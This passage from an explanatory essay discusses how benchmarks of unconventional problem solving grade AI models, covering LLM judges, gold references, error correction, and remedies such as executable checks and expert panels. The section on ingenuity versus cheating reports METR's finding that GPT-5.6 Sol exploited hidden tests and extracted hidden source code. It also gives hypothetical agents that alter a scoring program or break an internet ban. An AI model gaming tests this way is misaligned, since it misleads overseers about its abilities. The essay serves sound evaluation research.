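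These measures also make it hard to compare models with people. GPT-4's average similarity was between 0.41 and 0.45 at best, while contestants named about 80% of the links correctly. An average of 0.45 could mean that 45% of responses matched perfectly and the rest scored zero, or that every response scored 0.45 and none reached the threshold. GPT-4 also lost marks for its format, because 8.2% of its responses repeated the clues after the link, as in "Fireplace tools (Spade, Brush, Poker, Tongs)". Against a gold answer of "Fireplace tools", that response would get only 0.5 on ROUGE-1.

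### Changing the judge or the reference

An LLM judge can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. On the puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, exact match found only 45% to 60% of the answers that Sharma and colleagues counted as correct. Their LLM judge accepted the rest, which made up roughly half of every score.

Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same responses in a test of how much the choice of judge matters. Each pair of judges agreed on 95% to 97% of verdicts, and no tested model's score moved by more than 1.6 points. None of the judges favoured its own developer's models by as much as a point. Smaller judges were much less reliable. On answers from open models, Llama 3.1 8B was 14 points more lenient than Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter.

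Sharma and colleagues also compared different versions of the gold answers. People on the site usually hide their solutions in spoiler blocks, so the first version used the first block of each accepted answer. For one puzzle this produced "B and A in a Bacon cipher", a step in the reasoning. The solution, TRON, came three blocks later. This method gave a wrong reference for five of 50 sampled puzzles. The researchers then had Opus 4.8 read each accepted answer in full and copy out the solution. A human reviewer confirmed 46 of the 50 new references, found unnecessary explanation in two and couldn't verify the other two.

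The better references lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 68.9% to 66.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 76.0% to 74.8%. Scores fell because the judge had sometimes accepted partial answers to multi-part puzzles when the reference contained only part of the answer. The judge could also see the full accepted answer, which compensated for most of the bad references. Bad references would probably distort scores more on a benchmark whose judge sees only a short reference.

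Sharma and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of judge. This is true of their three strong judges, since changing the reference moved the score by up to 2.8 points and changing the judge moved it by up to 1.6. But switching to a weak judge would have moved the score far more than either change.

Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. All three had to compare each response with the reference without solving the puzzle themselves, so they would all tend to reject a valid answer that the reference leaves out. If about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer, as Sharma and colleagues estimate, this could lower a model's score by up to 5 points. Some of the missing answers may be easy to find, because people who post puzzles typically confirm other valid solutions in the comments.

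### When the judge reads the case for the gold answer

CreativityBench accepts only one object, and one part of it, for each household task. To check whether the models' other choices were worse, Qian and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compare them with the accepted answers. They report that it chose the accepted answer more than 95% of the time.

The judge first read an earlier comparison between the gold answer and the part the model had chosen, then scored how convincing the model's choice remained. A score of 0 meant the gold answer was clearly better, 1 meant the two were close, and 2 meant the model's choice should replace the gold answer.

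Qian and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.17 when the model chose the wrong object and 1.27 when it chose the right object but the wrong part. An average of 1.27 equals 0.135 on the original scale, so at least 6.8% of those choices must have scored 1 or 2. The 95% figure therefore seems to include some close cases as wins for the gold answer.

The design could in principle have found a superior alternative, because the judge could give a 2 and a model might describe a better way to use an object than the earlier comparison had considered. But another language model had already removed the objects it judged better than the gold answer or too close to call. The remaining comparisons therefore favoured the gold answer, and the judge read them before giving its verdict. We would expect a high win rate if the screening worked, but also if the judge merely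 repeated the conclusion in its prompt.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could show the judge a discarded object that had beaten the gold answer, along with an argument for the gold answer. If the judge chose the gold answer in this test but preferred the other object when it saw both solutions without labels or arguments, its choice depended on the argument.

The screening criteria also included how common a use is in everyday life. An object that worked just as well could therefore lose because its use was less familiar, even though the benchmark is about unusual uses.

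Qian and colleagues next examined why the gold answer was better than the model's choice, using 10% of each model's failures. Flash-Lite sorted the reasons into four groups: the model's choice wouldn't physically work, it was impractical, it was risky or broke a constraint, or it worked but less well than the gold answer. The first group was by far the largest. Models often chose objects with the wrong shape, material or mechanics, or attributed features to objects that didn't have them. Qian and colleagues conclude that most failures were mismatched solutions, not just weaker alternatives.

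However, for this analysis Flash-Lite received only a sentence explaining why the gold answer had won, without the task or the model's answer. If that sentence repeated the argument from the earlier comparison, the analysis mostly describes that argument. Two other language models chose the same main category in 83% and 91% of cases, which shows that models classify the sentences similarly, but not that the sentences are true.

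The judge's feasibility ratings give some reason to doubt the claim that most of the failed choices were physically unsuitable. The judge rated how feasible each proposed action was in itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.39 when it chose the gold object and part, and 4.30 when it chose a different object. GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher with a different object (4.46) than with the gold answer (4.26). The claim fits some open models better, such as Qwen3-14B, whose average fell from 3.41 with the gold answer to 2.39 with a different object.

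Ten people with a technical background also attempted 100 of the tasks, then reviewed the gold answers and the justifications for them. They rated the case for the gold answers 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness, with 63% agreement between reviewers. These results give the gold answers moderate support.

### How closely judges agree with people

Other recent studies compare LLM judges' ratings with people's, and the results depend heavily on what is being judged. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on 139 suggested uses for objects. Its ratings had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.64 with the average of two human raters, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 between the two people. The judge came closest to human reliability on originality and did less well on usefulness and surprise. For practical problems, reliability on usefulness matters more, because the grader's main job is to notice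 when a clever idea wouldn't work.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) had GPT-5.1 and two people choose the more original of two research proposals. It reports 72.4% agreement, although its count of 43 out of 60 is 71.7%. Guessing would produce about 50%, and with only 60 comparisons the margin of error is about 11 points.

LLM judges and people agree less on longer creative writing. For stories written by people, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.23 between the judge's and people's ratings of creativity. If there are no ties, they put two stories in the same order about 62% of the time. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, so the judge was apparently better at assessing how detailed a story was than whether the detail made it more creative.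 *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.16 between LLM scores and human reviewers' scores.

Some of the disagreement may come from different standards. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) compared how much weight people and six models give various criteria, and found that they differed most on context. Context matters for household problems too, since heating a foil-wrapped pizza with an iron is reasonable in a hotel room but strange in a kitchen with an oven.

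Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) used a panel of three LLMs, and one of the researchers rated 60 items without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher agreed with the panel's majority on 66% of 150 judgements. Agreement was 75% on the 96 where the panel was unanimous, which implies only about 50% on the other 54. A split panel is therefore a good reason to ask a person, but the researcher also disagreed with a quarter of the unanimous verdicts. The ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers used only unanimous items, but this check wouldn't catch an error that all three judges share.

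People don't fully agree either, even on whether a *MacGyver* problem has a solution. *CreativityPrism* (2025) therefore measures agreement among human raters before evaluating the LLM judge. It keeps a task only if the raters reach a Fleiss' kappa (like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters) of at least 0.4, which indicates moderate agreement. It then leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the LLM is closer to the remaining raters than that person is, allowing a small margin.

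### Correcting for judge error

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and 30% of a model's answers are good. Out of every 100 answers, the judge accepts 27 of the 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 bad ones, so the model's reported score is 41%.

In general, if t is the true score, s is the share of good answers that the judge accepts and f is the share of bad answers that it accepts, then

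reported score = s × t + f × (1 − t).

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (reported score − f) / (s − f) = (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30.

If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the ranking stays correct, but the measured differences between models shrink. Here, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.

The correction requires s and f, which researchers usually estimate by having people check a sample. If people check 50 bad answers and find that the judge accepted 20% of them, the margin of error is about 11 points. In this example, each point of error in f changes the corrected score by about one point, so the correction could be off by as much as the error it removes. The correction becomes less stable as s and f get closer, and it can't be done if they are equal. With these error rates, it also turns a reported score of 15% into an impossible −7%, which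 suggests that the sample was too small or that the error rates don't apply to that model.

The more serious problem is that judges may make different errors on different models. The table shows three hypothetical models that each answer correctly 30% of the time. The last column applies the correction with the usual rates of 90% and 20%.

| Model | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Reported score | "Corrected" score |
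|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answers | 90% | 20% | 41% | 30% |
| Good answers that look strange | 60% | 20% | 32% | 17% |
| Bad answers that sound convincing | 90% | 35% | 51.5% | 45% |

The correction makes the last two models look even further apart, although they are equally accurate. This is a realistic risk in a test of unconventional solutions, because a judge can easily mistake an unfamiliar solution for a bad one. Researchers should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model and, if they can, for usual and unusual answers.

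Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false acceptance. A judge that accepts 20% of bad answers will accept at least one of five bad answers 67% of the time, if its errors are independent. A model that gave only bad answers would then have a reported pass@5 of 67%.

The correction also assumes that each answer is either good or bad. It can work when graders judge whether a plan would succeed, but not when they judge originality, since people may disagree about that without anyone being mistaken.

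### Ingenuity or a broken rule?

People may agree that a model passed a test but dispute the way it did so. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

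| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all data on several informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

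The phrase "expected constraints" is awkward for tests of unconventional problem solving, which are supposed to reward unexpected solutions. To separate ingenuity from cheating, it helps to ask whether the stated rules allowed the action and whether the result would still be useful if it weren't being scored.

Standing the candle on the tack box passes both tests, since Duncker supplied the box and the candle does burn on the wall. In a computer version of the water-jar problem, an agent might use 3A − B when the designers had listed only the other two solutions. That solution is legitimate regardless of its efficiency score. If the agent instead changes the recorded water level to 20, it satisfies the scoring program without measuring any water.

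Other cases pass only one of the tests. An agent that tries all 1,000 codes on a three-digit lock opens the door and may have broken no rule, but it hasn't shown that it understood the clue. Calling this cheating would be unfair, because the designers could have limited the number of attempts. An agent that repairs a faulty program by ignoring a ban on internet access and finding the fix online has broken a rule, even though the repair is useful. The repair may deserve credit as a piece of work, but not as a solution to the assigned task.

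METR thinks that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Benchmark designers should therefore tell the model what the restrictions are, and report solutions that follow them separately from those that break them. Designers can also prohibit newly discovered loopholes in the next round, but then they need to retest older models under the new instructions.

### Four remedies

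Executable checks don't need a gold answer when a program can test the result directly. A checker for the water jars can accept any permitted sequence of pourings that gives 20 units, even one the designers didn't think of, and a physics simulator does the same for the actions it models. But METR's results show that a model may exploit the checker, so the model shouldn't be able to read or change the test, and somebody should inspect a sample of successful runs. Executable checks also can't easily grade a written plan for a cookie jar.

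A benchmark rejects fewer good solutions when it has several reference answers. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek et al., 2026) adapts EscapeBench's game engine to create MUTATE, which has ten scenarios with four accepted solutions for each phase. In one scenario, a player can deal with a beehive by removing it while wearing protection, calming the bees with smoke, finding an expert's number on a flyer, or luring the swarm to a tree. The agent gets four attempts, and the program blocks any solution the agent has already used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 30 of the 56 solutions, GPT-5.4 found 27, and people found about 45 on average.

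If an agent is equally likely to choose any of the four solutions, a benchmark that accepts only one will miss three-quarters of its successes. But a fifth good solution would still fail in MUTATE. Park and colleagues therefore have an LLM judge rate the reasoning behind attempts that don't immediately succeed. This gives credit for ideas outside the list, but it can again reward plausible reasoning that doesn't work. GPT-5.4-mini found only nine solutions, yet the judge rated its failed actions as slightly better justified than Claude Sonnet 4.6's (3.45 against 3.35).

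Blind expert panels are more suitable when no program can test the answer and nobody can list all the good ones. The experts shouldn't know which answer is the reference answer or whether a person or a model wrote it, and they should judge feasibility before reading any justification. Reporting each expert's verdict, not only the majority's, shows which answers are in dispute. The main drawback is cost, so a panel may be most useful for unusual answers, those that LLM judges disagree on, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because LLM judges can all make the same mistake.

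Appeals let a model's developers, or anyone else, argue that the benchmark wrongly rejected an answer. They are an easy way to find missing references, but they correct only wrongful rejections. In the earlier example with a true score of 30%, the judge wrongly rejects 30 out of 1,000 answers and wrongly accepts 140. If appeals correct all 30 rejections and nobody reviews the accepted answers, the reported score rises from 41% to 44%, further from the true score. A fair process also has to let people challenge accepted answers. When a successful appeal adds a new solution to the references, the benchmark's designers should rescore every model's saved answers, because an earlier model may have lost credit for the same solution.
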